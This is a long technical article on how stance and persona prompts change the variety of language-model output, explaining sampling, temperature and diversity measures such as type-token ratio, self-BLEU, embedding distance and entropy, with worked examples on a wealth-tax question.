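# How stance and persona prompts affect the variety of language model output

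## Stance prompts, persona prompts and unconditioned generation

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written prompt. Besides setting a task, many prompts specify the side the text should take or describe the person whose voice it should imitate. Researchers use such prompts to simulate survey respondents and create training data, and someone running a network of fake accounts can use them to write posts in bulk. When a model receives the same stance or persona instruction many times, the resulting texts may be more or less similar to each other than texts written without it. A loss of variety is called homogenisation, a term that means little unless the comparison texts are specified.

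Take the question of taxes on the wealthy, and three ways of putting it to a model:

- With no further instruction: "Should governments raise taxes on the wealthy?"
- With a stance: "Should governments raise taxes on the wealthy? Argue in favour."
- With a persona: "You are an elementary school teacher. Should governments raise taxes on the wealthy?"

The first prompt will usually produce a balanced answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a sample reply to almost the same question. The reply has one paragraph on revenue and fairness, one on lost investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about weighing the two. Users can also get a one-sided argument by asking for one. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a request to argue for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and it marks a refusal as a violation. The response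 to the teacher prompt is harder to predict. It will probably mention schools, but the prompt doesn't indicate what this teacher thinks about tax.

Output from the first prompt is unconditioned generation: the same model and the same task, with no stance or persona specified.

### What each kind of prompt fixes

A stance is an author's position on an issue: in favour, against or neutral. A stance prompt is an instruction to argue for or against a stated position. In *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024) used simple stance prompts to generate training comments for a classifier that sorts political posts by side. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write what a user in a discussion forum would post on a given question. Half of the prompts described the user as someone who "is in favor" and half as someone who "is not in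 favor", with the wording otherwise identical.

A persona prompt is an instruction to write as a described person, role or member of a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the prompts of 47 papers and finds three common formats. Some prompts address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some refer to a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some present an interview in which the persona has already stated her gender or race. A prompt may describe the identity in ordinary words, give it as a filled-in survey category, or only hint at it through a name like "Ms. Hernandez".

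Personas also differ in length. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) describes the same 20 people at four levels of detail. The shortest version is one sentence giving the person's occupation. The second adds name, age, race, gender and location. The third, at about 60 words, adds education, income, religion and political leaning. The longest adds a life story of roughly 150 words.

At some point on that scale, a persona begins to imply a stance. A teacher may hold any view on taxes, but giving the teacher a political leaning narrows the likely views. A single prompt can also be both a persona and a stance. In one example in OpenAI's document, a developer tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. The prompt is worded as a persona, but the person's only attribute is an opinion. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined the two in *Argument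 Collapse*, using a prompt that supplied an author's background, central claim and tone and told the model not to drift from the claim.

At the other extreme, some personas include no opinions. The prompts in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) combine five two-way personality traits into 32 profiles, and the story prompts apply the profile to tone, voice, imagery and pacing. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) similarly treats persona prompting as a way to simulate how different people would express similar information. Such prompts could raise lexical variety (differences in wording) while leaving semantic variety (differences in meaning) about the same. When a prompt sets both a stance and a persona, an experimenter has to test each separately to tell which one changed the variety.

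### Why one prompt gives many texts

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) writes it out:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

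The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats, a process called sampling. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a different word in the first sentence can change the rest of the text, and two runs of the same prompt rarely match.

Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. The model's raw output is a score $z$ for each token, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

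$$P_T(t) = \frac{e^{z(t)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z(t_j)/T}}$$

Suppose only three words could follow "The sun is shining and the sky is", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| clear | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| bright | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become almost equally likely (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). According to NYU's user guide *Effect of Temperature*, a model completing a half-sentence about the sky should produce little besides "blue" at 0.1 and occasionally "peculiar shade of chartreuse" at 2.0.

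High temperatures make unsuitable tokens more likely. In an example from *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), the probabilities at temperature 2 are so flat that it takes 51,845 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary to make up 90% of the total, and most of those tokens cannot be sensible continuations.

Temperature changes how often the model picks less likely tokens, but it never changes the order of the candidates, so "Blue" leads in every column of the table. A stance or persona prompt can change the order because it is part of the context on which all the probabilities depend. Adding "Argue in favour", for example, can move a token from near the bottom of the list to the top, which changes which texts the model is likely to produce.

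### Post-training and the default voice

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and at that stage it continues in whatever voice the text suggests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good behaviour.

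One apparent side effect is that temperature has much less influence on the output. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a test on versions of OLMo, an open family of models, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Only the version labelled SFT, for supervised fine-tuning on example answers, responded appreciably, with the similarity score among its own stories falling from 99.2 to 76.9. The paper links this to earlier findings that post-training distorts a model's probabilities. That is plausible, because if one token's logit is 8 higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up still appears only about once in 3,000 draws at temperature 1. Yao likewise found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect across seven chat models and 100 opinion questions.

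Some developers no longer let users change the temperature of certain models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a request sets a non-default temperature, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation. Users who want more varied text from these models have to change the prompt.

Post-training also gives models a default character, so their unconditioned output is not neutral. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models while the models played up to 275 roles, and compared it with the activity behind ordinary answers. The ordinary activity lay at one extreme of the main dimension on which the roles differed, close to "generalist", "interpreter" and "synthesizer" and, in two of the three models, far from "fool" and "zealot". Comparing a persona with "no persona" therefore means comparing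 two characters, one of them a careful, even-tempered generalist.

A model given a persona can still answer as its default assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models told to act as a lawyer or a researcher typically still identified themselves as an AI. Lutz and colleagues removed answers in which the model had reverted to the assistant before they measured anything. If researchers skip that step, some of the similarity they find among personas may come from the assistant.

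### Variety belongs to a set

To compare meanings, researchers use another model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Yao's embeddings have 1,536 numbers each. Two posts that call a wealth tax fair in different words should have embeddings close to each other, and a post about capital flight should be further away. The average distance between all pairs is one measure of how varied a collection is.

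Variety in this sense is a property of a set of outputs, not of a single text. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool that reruns a prompt up to twenty times and compares the outputs, also reports "lexical diversity" for individual texts. For one prompt, it was 48% at temperature 0 and 61% at temperature 2. This percentage describes the vocabulary within one text, so twenty identical copies of the second text would each score 61% despite having no variety between them. The second text was also shorter (382 words against 456), which by itself tends to raise the score because there is less room to repeat words.

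For the same reason, a set of texts can be repetitive even if each one is good. Kim and colleagues compared people's essays for *New York Times* debates with five models' essays on the same questions. They gave six automatic evaluators 550 pairs, each a human essay and a model essay with the same main argument. Five evaluators favoured the model essays in 89% or more of the debates; the sixth, built to score creative writing, showed no clear preference. But in debates where people and models shared a main argument, 9.1% of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in the sample made substantially the same point.

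### Three comparisons

The measured effect of a stance prompt on variety depends on what the output is compared with. Ten texts generated with "Argue in favour" may be at least as varied as unconditioned output, much less varied than what human supporters write, and even less varied relative to a mixed collection. Reports of "more" or "less" diversity often omit the comparison.

Comparing the ten texts with ten unconditioned ones isolates the effect of the instruction, provided the model, question and settings stay the same. A stance prompt should narrow the set because it excludes half the debate, but balanced answers that all cover the same points for and against are also alike, however many points each one covers. Yao's counts show that breadth within a text and variety across texts can move in opposite directions. With no persona, the answers to a question contained 338 separate statements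 of opinion on average. With the longest personas they contained only 204, but those statements differed more in meaning. The persona answers came from 20 different personas, however, so the result doesn't show how varied 20 answers from a single persona would be.

Model output that argues one side should be compared with writing by people who hold the same view. Otherwise the people's disagreement with each other counts as variety, and any one-sided set will look less varied beside it. The essays that share a main argument come close to this. Kim and colleagues gave each of five models the background, claim and tone of several human writers in turn. On average, 18.4% of a model's supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human rate. When all five models received the profile of a single writer, the figure fell to 6.8%, so changing the profile produced more variety than changing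 the model. The evidence is thin, with 16 debates and 62 human essays, but the comparison with like-minded people is the one that matters for spotting coordinated posts, where the difficulty is telling accounts directed by one actor from real supporters who happen to agree.

A single stance will nearly always look narrow compared with a pool of many stances, mostly because of arithmetic. Ten texts in favour and ten against make 190 pairs, 100 of which match a text in favour with one against. Even if the ten texts on each side were identical, more than half of all pairs would differ. Wagner and colleagues' comments are half for and half against by design, and they fall into two distinct groups, as a classifier's training set should. A wide spread across the whole collection doesn't show whether the comments within either half repeat each other.

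The variety of output also depends on who chose the personas and for what purpose. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) treats persona selection as a problem of designing the whole set, and concludes that the personas that best represent a population are not necessarily those that elicit the widest range of ideas.

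## How variety among texts is measured

Comparing ten stance-prompted posts with ten unconditioned ones requires a measure of how varied each set is. Some measures count repeated words and phrases, and others compare the texts' embeddings. The two approaches can rank the same sets in opposite orders, and most measures are also affected by things other than variety, such as text length.

### Counting words and phrases

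The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text or collection by the total number of words:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

Distinct-n does the same for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-2, for instance, covers two-word sequences:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

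A higher score on either measure means more variety. Both scores tend to fall as texts get longer, a weakness that *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes for single words. In *Beware of Words* (2024), Martínez, Hernández and colleagues counted 52,778 words in 126 ChatGPT essays, with 4,551 distinct words among them. The resulting ratio, below 0.09, is far lower than LLMbench's scores for single answers.

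Several measures correct for text length. Root TTR divides by the square root of the total (19.8 for those essays), and moving-average TTR takes the mean over windows of a fixed size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses an expectation-adjusted version of distinct-n. This version divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same quantity of random draws. For two-word sequences, the adjusted score is almost the same as the plain one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs and 1,000 random draws would nearly all be different.

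Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how far a text's n-grams overlap with those of one or more reference texts, and self-BLEU scores each text $y_i$ against the others in its set:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\left(y_i, \{y_j\}_{j \neq i}\right)$$

A lower self-BLEU score means more variety. Some researchers average over pairs of texts instead of comparing each text with all the others at once, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute for large collections. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 short instructions.

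The compression ratio is much faster. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so a repetitive collection shrinks more:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A higher compression ratio means more repetition and less variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* inverts the ratio in its prose, but its formula and results divide the original size by the compressed size. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used the compression ratio to measure the variety of models' arguments because pairwise measures were too slow. The ratio also depends on text length, and gzip only matches strings within 32 kilobytes of each other, so it misses repeats further apart.

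### Comparing meanings

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated texts. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, $d_{ij}$, and averaging over every pair in a set of $n$ texts gives the mean pairwise cosine distance:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Rao's quadratic entropy, a measure from ecology, is the average distance between two texts picked at random when the same text can come up twice:

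$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{d}$$

Higher values of the mean distance and $Q$ both indicate more variety. $Q$ is lower only because it includes each text's zero distance from itself. It is three quarters of the mean distance with four texts and 98% with 50, so comparing $Q$ across small sets of different sizes requires care. Both measures depend on the embedding model and reduce a whole set to one average.

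### A worked example

The following three sets of posts are invented. One set repeats itself, one makes four different arguments, and one makes the same claim in four wordings. Every post has six words, so length can't affect the comparison.

| Post | Repetitive | Varied | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wealth tax is only fair. | A wealth tax would fund schools. | A wealth tax is only fair. |
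| 2 | A wealth tax is simply fair. | The rich pay less than nurses. | Justice demands that billionaires contribute more. |
| 3 | A wealth tax is basic fairness. | Vast fortunes buy the rich influence. | Rich people should pay their share. |
| 4 | A wealth tax is only right. | A tax would slow inherited privilege. | Levies on vast fortunes seem just. |

The repetitive set has 24 words, of which 10 are different: a, wealth, tax, is, only, fair, simply, basic, fairness and right. Its type-token ratio is 10/24, or 0.42. Each post contains five two-word sequences, making 20 in total. Three of them ("a wealth", "wealth tax" and "tax is") appear in all four posts and "is only" appears in two, so only 10 of the sequences are different. The set's distinct-2 is therefore 10/20, or 0.50.

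The varied set has 24 words, of which 19 are distinct, for a ratio of 0.79. Only two of its word pairs, "the rich" and "tax would", occur twice, so distinct-2 is 18/20, or 0.90.

Suppose an embedding model gave these cosine similarities:

| Pair of posts | Repetitive | Varied | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
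| 2 and 3 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| **Mean similarity** | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| **Mean distance** | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The word counts and the embeddings agree on the repetitive and varied sets. The reworded set never uses a word twice, so its type-token ratio and distinct-2 are 1.00, higher than for the varied set. But its mean distance is only 0.15, because all four posts say that taxing wealth is fair.

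Quite different sets can also have the same mean distance. Suppose someone posts two messages twice each, and the messages are 0.63 apart. Two of the six pairs then have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 0.63, so the mean is 0.42, the same as in the varied set. The average distance from each post to its nearest neighbour does differ, at 0 for the duplicated messages and 0.37 for the varied posts. For this reason, *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) reports nearest-neighbour distance as well as the mean. It also reports a measure of how evenly texts spread across clusters.

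### When wording and meaning disagree

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested whether measures of variety can distinguish new content from rewording. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then picked one response and rephrased it five times. A measure of variety in content should give the five different responses a higher score than the five rephrasings.

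For replies to Reddit comments, the rank correlation between a set's score and its type was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for the best embedding measure and 0.63 for human raters. For story endings, the figures were 0.57, 0.77 and 0.85. The best embedding measure did better than distinct-n but worse than the human raters, although newer embedding models may have narrowed the gap with humans.

The ranking was reversed for temperature, which distinct-n tracked more closely than the human raters did in the Reddit task (0.89 against 0.81). Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes how a text is worded. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) found a similar pattern in stories by newer models. Higher temperatures raised lexical variety, but semantic variety showed no consistent trend.

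Guo and colleagues' benchmark covers six model families and five tasks, from translation to story writing, with 10,000 inputs per task. The correlation between lexical and semantic variety was −0.14, so neither is a good predictor of the other. In the story task, post-trained models used a wider range of words than their base versions, but their sentence structures and meanings were less varied. Measuring only word variety would have suggested that post-training increased variety overall. Adding "be as creative as possible" to the prompt had little effect on any of these measures. The benchmark uses one output per input, so its scores don't show how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly.

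Measures of variety agree better when averaged over many sets of texts. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared five ways of generating texts across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and n-gram measures, embeddings and ratings by a language model led to the same conclusions about which methods gave more diverse output. The measures agreed less on individual sets of ten responses. N-gram scores were already near their maximum for sets that the language model rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance continued to rise at higher ratings.

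Both approaches miss some differences between texts. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither n-grams nor cosine distance reliably captured whether solutions to a maths problem used different strategies, and the result was the same with four embedding models. Researchers interested in the variety of arguments can count them directly, as Kim and colleagues did with their rate of unique arguments.

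### Variety within and between sources

A pool of texts from several models or personas can be varied because each source is varied, or because the sources differ from each other. Ecologists distinguish alpha diversity (within each source), beta diversity (between sources) and gamma diversity (in the whole pool). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with two forests that contain the same 50 species. In one forest every plot has all 50 species, and in the other each plot has a single species that differs from plot to plot. A count over the whole forest gives 50 species in both cases.

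With stance and persona prompts, alpha is within-condition variety and gamma is pooled variety. Rao's quadratic entropy splits neatly between the levels:

$$Q_\gamma = Q_\alpha + Q_\beta$$

This holds exactly when every source contributes the same number of texts and $Q_\beta$ is the variance between the sources' average embeddings.

Suppose one persona wrote the repetitive posts above, which have a $Q$ of 0.06. A second persona writes four equally repetitive posts saying that a wealth tax drives away investment, and posts by different personas are 0.50 apart on average. Two posts drawn at random from the pool are equally likely to be by the same persona or by different ones, so $Q_\gamma$ is the average of 0.06 and 0.50, or 0.28. The pool's $Q$ is almost five times that of either persona, and nearly four fifths of it (0.22) comes from the difference between the personas.

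Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times each. The average $Q$ within a model was 0.191, and the pooled $Q$ was 0.341, so an average model alone showed more than half of the pooled variety. Studies of whole persona populations also use measures such as how much of the possible range the personas cover and how many dimensions they differ along.

### Length, format and topic

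Length can change which model appears most repetitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares six models' summaries of the same news articles. StableLM wrote the longest summaries, averaging 133 words, and had the highest compression ratio, 2.72 compared with 2.54 for Llama-2. When every summary was cut to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 had by far the highest ratio, at 2.96, and StableLM's fell to 2.39. Cutting texts is a crude fix because it ignores any repetition in the parts removed. Guo and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 40,000 n-grams from each collection.

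This matters for stance and persona prompts because changing a prompt often changes the response's length. In one test by Schaeffer and colleagues, asking the model to write as a poet made metaphors about a quarter shorter, and asking it to draw on an unexpected field made them three times as long. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) warns that n-gram measures can penalise post-trained models just for writing longer answers.

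Embedding measures may be less sensitive to length. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 study of 13 models, answers to school maths problems averaged 137 words and had a diversity score of 0.128. Answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, averaged 142 words and scored 0.262. Because the tasks differ, the comparison doesn't show how the score changes when answers to the same question get longer.

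Shared format is another source of similarity. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested whether different models give similar answers to creative prompts. They gave 102 people and 22 models three structured tests: listing creative uses for an object, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated words. They chose these tests over stories because shared habits of phrasing could make models look alike even when their ideas differed. Their main analysis used seven models, each from a different developer. The average distance between models' answers was lower than between people's on all three tests: 0.459 against 0.738 for creative uses, 0.534 against 0.835 for word chains, and 0.665 against 0.819 for unrelated words.

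The last two tests fix the format, but the creative-uses test leaves it fairly open. Wenger and Kenett therefore tried three versions of that prompt:

- The first asked for short sentences or phrases and gave three examples. The models' answers were longer than people's, and the distance between models was 0.427.
- The second said that single words were acceptable and gave shorter examples. The distance was 0.466.
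- The third removed the examples. Answer lengths came closest to people's, and the distance was 0.459.

Wenger and Kenett then repeated the analysis with one-word answers only. The distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, so models were still more alike, but the difference had halved from 0.28 to 0.14. They describe the effect of structure as small, based on the three prompts, but the one-word result means it could be larger. Dropping the longer answers also removes content, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of format.

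The study also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Telling the models to be bold and original and promising $200 for the best score raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576. Telling them to be bland, soulless robots also raised it, to 0.492. Both figures are well below the human level.

A shared topic also makes texts look similar. The 2025 "Artificial Hivemind" paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported that many models converge on similar answers, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison on responses from the same project. They measured the similarity of pairs of answers to one prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a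 river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

A similarity of 0.7 between two posts about a wealth tax may only reflect their shared topic. Some convergence remained, since the original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of the 0.7 comes from the topic and how much from a style the models share.

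### Sample size and embedding model

Adding texts lowers the type-token ratio even if the source hasn't changed. The first two posts of the repetitive set have 7 different words out of 12, a ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.42 for all four. Mean pairwise distance doesn't fall just because texts are added, but it can vary a lot between samples of only a few texts.

The choice of embedding model determines which differences between texts are measured. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the mean pairwise distances were nearly identical, at 0.825 and 0.824. With one trained on writing style, they were 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays. The model essays in this collection were therefore less diverse in style but not in meaning. The two embedding models score on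 different scales, so the 0.825 and the 0.348 can't be compared. Repeating an analysis with a second embedding model of the same kind, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, shows whether a result depends on the particular embedding model used.

### Removing superficial variation

Names, numbers and quotations can make formulaic texts look different from one another. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured variety before and after masking such details. They compared six models' output with 1,477 maths problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments by teachers on students' essays. In the maths problems, they replaced names, variables and numbers with generic labels. In the comments, they masked quotations from the essay and any suggested wording.

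They also drew 20 random samples of model output, each the same size as the human set, and averaged the results. They removed unsolvable problems and inaccurate comments from both the human and model texts. This filtering matters because nonsense can be very varied. Guo and colleagues found exceptionally high lexical variety in the output of a model that had barely begun training and was producing random tokens.

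Before masking, the models' essay comments were 27–50% more similar to each other, as measured by embeddings, than the teachers' comments were. After masking, they were 48–59% more similar. Tan and colleagues infer that more of the models' apparent variety came from superficial details, such as the passage a comment quoted.

Masking had the opposite effect in maths, where the models' problems were 41–112% more similar to each other than the human-written ones before masking, but only 17–60% more similar afterwards. Names and numbers had contributed more to the variety of the human-written problems than to that of the models' problems. Masking can therefore increase or decrease the measured difference between two sets. Because the labels make all the texts more alike, only comparisons between masked sets are informative.

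Masking also showed that some gains in variety were shallow. Tan and colleagues tried prompts that asked for 20 responses at once, either sampled from the full range of possible answers or deliberately diverse. These prompts made maths problems from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash less repetitive, but masking removed 25–51% of the improvement in self-BLEU. Gains were also limited when the problems were sorted by the work they set for students. Across the models, 81% of the problems from ordinary prompts asked for a calculation, compared with about 49% of the human-written ones. The diversity prompts lowered the share to 64%, but problems that asked students to analyse reasoning or connect representations remained almost as rare as before.

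### What a fair comparison holds constant

A study of stance or persona prompts should report within-condition and pooled variety separately, and use at least one lexical and one semantic measure. Between each condition and its comparison set, it should at a minimum keep the following the same:

- the question and the requested format
- the model and its sampling settings, when both sets come from models
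- the number of texts per question
- the length of the texts, by matching, cutting or resampling them
- the quality filter and any masking
- the exact version of each measure, including the embedding model

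## Why a stance prompt can narrow what a model writes

If a model's unprompted answers are a mixture of the stances, a stance prompt makes its output less varied on average. Chat models' unprompted answers often aren't such a mixture, and other causes can also narrow or widen the output. Researchers have measured several of these causes, but mostly with personas, required words and open questions rather than instructions to argue for or against something.

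### The arithmetic of a mixture

Entropy measures how hard a random outcome is to predict. For outputs $y$ with probabilities $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A model that always gives the same output has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that gives four outputs equally often has 2 bits.

Suppose a model with no stance prompt first picks a stance $S$ at random and then writes a text $Y$ arguing for it. The joint entropy of stance and text can start from either one:

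$$H(S) + H(Y \mid S) = H(Y) + H(S \mid Y)$$

$H(Y \mid S)$ is the average entropy of the texts within a stance, weighted by how often the model picks each stance. $H(S \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the stance that remains after reading the text. Rearranging gives

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid S) + I(Y;S), \qquad I(Y;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y)$$

The mutual information, $I(Y;S)$, measures how much a text reveals about its stance. It is never negative, because on average reading a text can't make its stance harder to guess. Texts written from a single stance are therefore, on average across stances, no more varied than texts from the mixture.

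A single stance can still be more varied than the mixture if the model rarely takes it. Say the model picks stance A 90% of the time and always writes the same thing, while stance B leads to any of four outputs:

| | Stance A (90%) | Stance B (10%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 100% | 25% | 92.5% |
| Output 2 | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Output 3 | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Output 4 | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
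| **Entropy (bits)** | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

The weighted average of the two stances' entropies is 0.20 bits, below the mixture's 0.50, as the formula requires. But a prompt for stance B would quadruple the entropy, from 0.50 bits to about 2.

Average pairwise distance behaves similarly. Take two stances whose texts are 0.15 apart within a stance and 0.45 apart between stances. If a share $p$ of the texts argues one side, two texts drawn at random come from different sides with probability $2p(1-p)$, so their expected distance is

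$$D = 0.15 + 2p(1-p)\,(0.45 - 0.15)$$

An equal mixture of stances has a distance of 0.30, twice that of a single stance. If nine texts in ten already argue the same side, the mixture's distance is only 0.20, so fixing the stance reduces it much less.

An unprompted chat model's answers need not be a mixture of those the two stance prompts produce, because neither prompt would produce the model's usual balanced answer. The default answers can therefore be more or less varied than the one-sided ones. Suppose a stance prompt produces answers that are 0.15 apart on average. This raises variety by half if the default answers are 0.10 apart, but lowers it by about a third if they are 0.22 apart.

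### Low entropy in the assistant role

The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$H(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If a model's token entropy (its average uncertainty about the next token) falls while its texts stay the same length, it will write fewer different texts. But token entropy is a poor measure of variety in meaning, because choices between synonyms raise it just as choices between arguments do.

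Most measurements of model entropy are in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Zero nats corresponds to one option, and 1.61 nats to about five.

Post-training lowers token entropy more in some contexts than in others. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) had five post-trained models play the assistant in conversations on 30 open-ended topics, with a small model playing the user. Token entropy was significantly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. For one of the five, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting. These values correspond to choosing among about one and six equally likely tokens, respectively.

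The assistant's turns differ from the user's in both role and authorship, so G. and Lindsey tested the two effects separately. They took answers to 20 questions from Llama and four other models, and presented each answer to Llama as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and as plain text. In every format, Llama's entropy was lower on its own answers than on the other models', and it was lower still when its own answers appeared as the assistant's. The base version of Llama, which had only been pretrained, responded similarly to all five models' answers, and formatting made only a modest difference.

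Personas raised entropy slightly, so taking on a role does not always narrow output. Llama wrote answers under eight personas and then processed each answer under all eight. Entropy was low when Llama wrote and processed an answer under the same persona, and lowest when that persona was the default assistant. The assistant is therefore the most predictable of the characters tested, and a persona prompt moves the model away from it. However, the questions were simple ones with no side to take, such as how vaccines work.

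In the same study, G. and Lindsey also compared the content of answers from a post-trained model and its base version. They gave both models eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. On every prompt, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often. When they forced the answer to begin with a different topic, the post-trained model's entropy rose over the next few hundred tokens. They interpret this as a sign that the model settles on a topic before writing the first word.

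A stance prompt might similarly lead a model to keep producing the same argument. This is conjecture, because the prompts tested were about foods, sports and philosophers, not opinions. Training on human preferences could strengthen this tendency if evaluators prefer common arguments.

Predictable text may also make the text that follows it more predictable. In the base version of Llama, entropy stayed roughly flat through a text at temperature 1 but fell steadily at lower temperatures, as likely tokens accumulated. In the post-trained version with chat formatting, entropy tended to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as the model's own probabilities implied. When G. and Lindsey directly pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern that normally follows a surprising token, entropy rose, and it fell when they pushed the other way. An unusual character could therefore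 keep a model less certain for longer, which would fit the persona result, but the researchers say they have not identified the mechanism.

### Words that a character description fixes

A detailed persona can make some words almost certain to appear, even if it leaves the rest of the text open. Someone imitating Sherlock Holmes will sooner or later say "Baker Street" or "my dear Watson".

While developing a method to keep role-play characters consistent, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, measured token entropy in a model with profiles of about 2,000 tokens per character. They fitted two groups to the entropies, and did the same for maths solutions and open-ended chat:

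| Type of text | Mean entropy, lower group (nats) | Mean entropy, upper group (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play dialogue | 0.31 | 2.15 |
| Maths solutions | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Open-ended chat | 1.68 | 2.82 |

In role-play, tokens in the lower group had the equivalent of between one and two options each, and those in the upper group had almost nine. The two groups were also much more distinct than in maths or chat. The researchers labelled 100 low-entropy and 100 high-entropy tokens by hand. Of the low-entropy tokens, 72% belonged to terms specific to the character, 15% to catchphrases or marks of style, and 13% to expressions of the character's values. The high-entropy tokens were mostly fillers, greetings and transitions.

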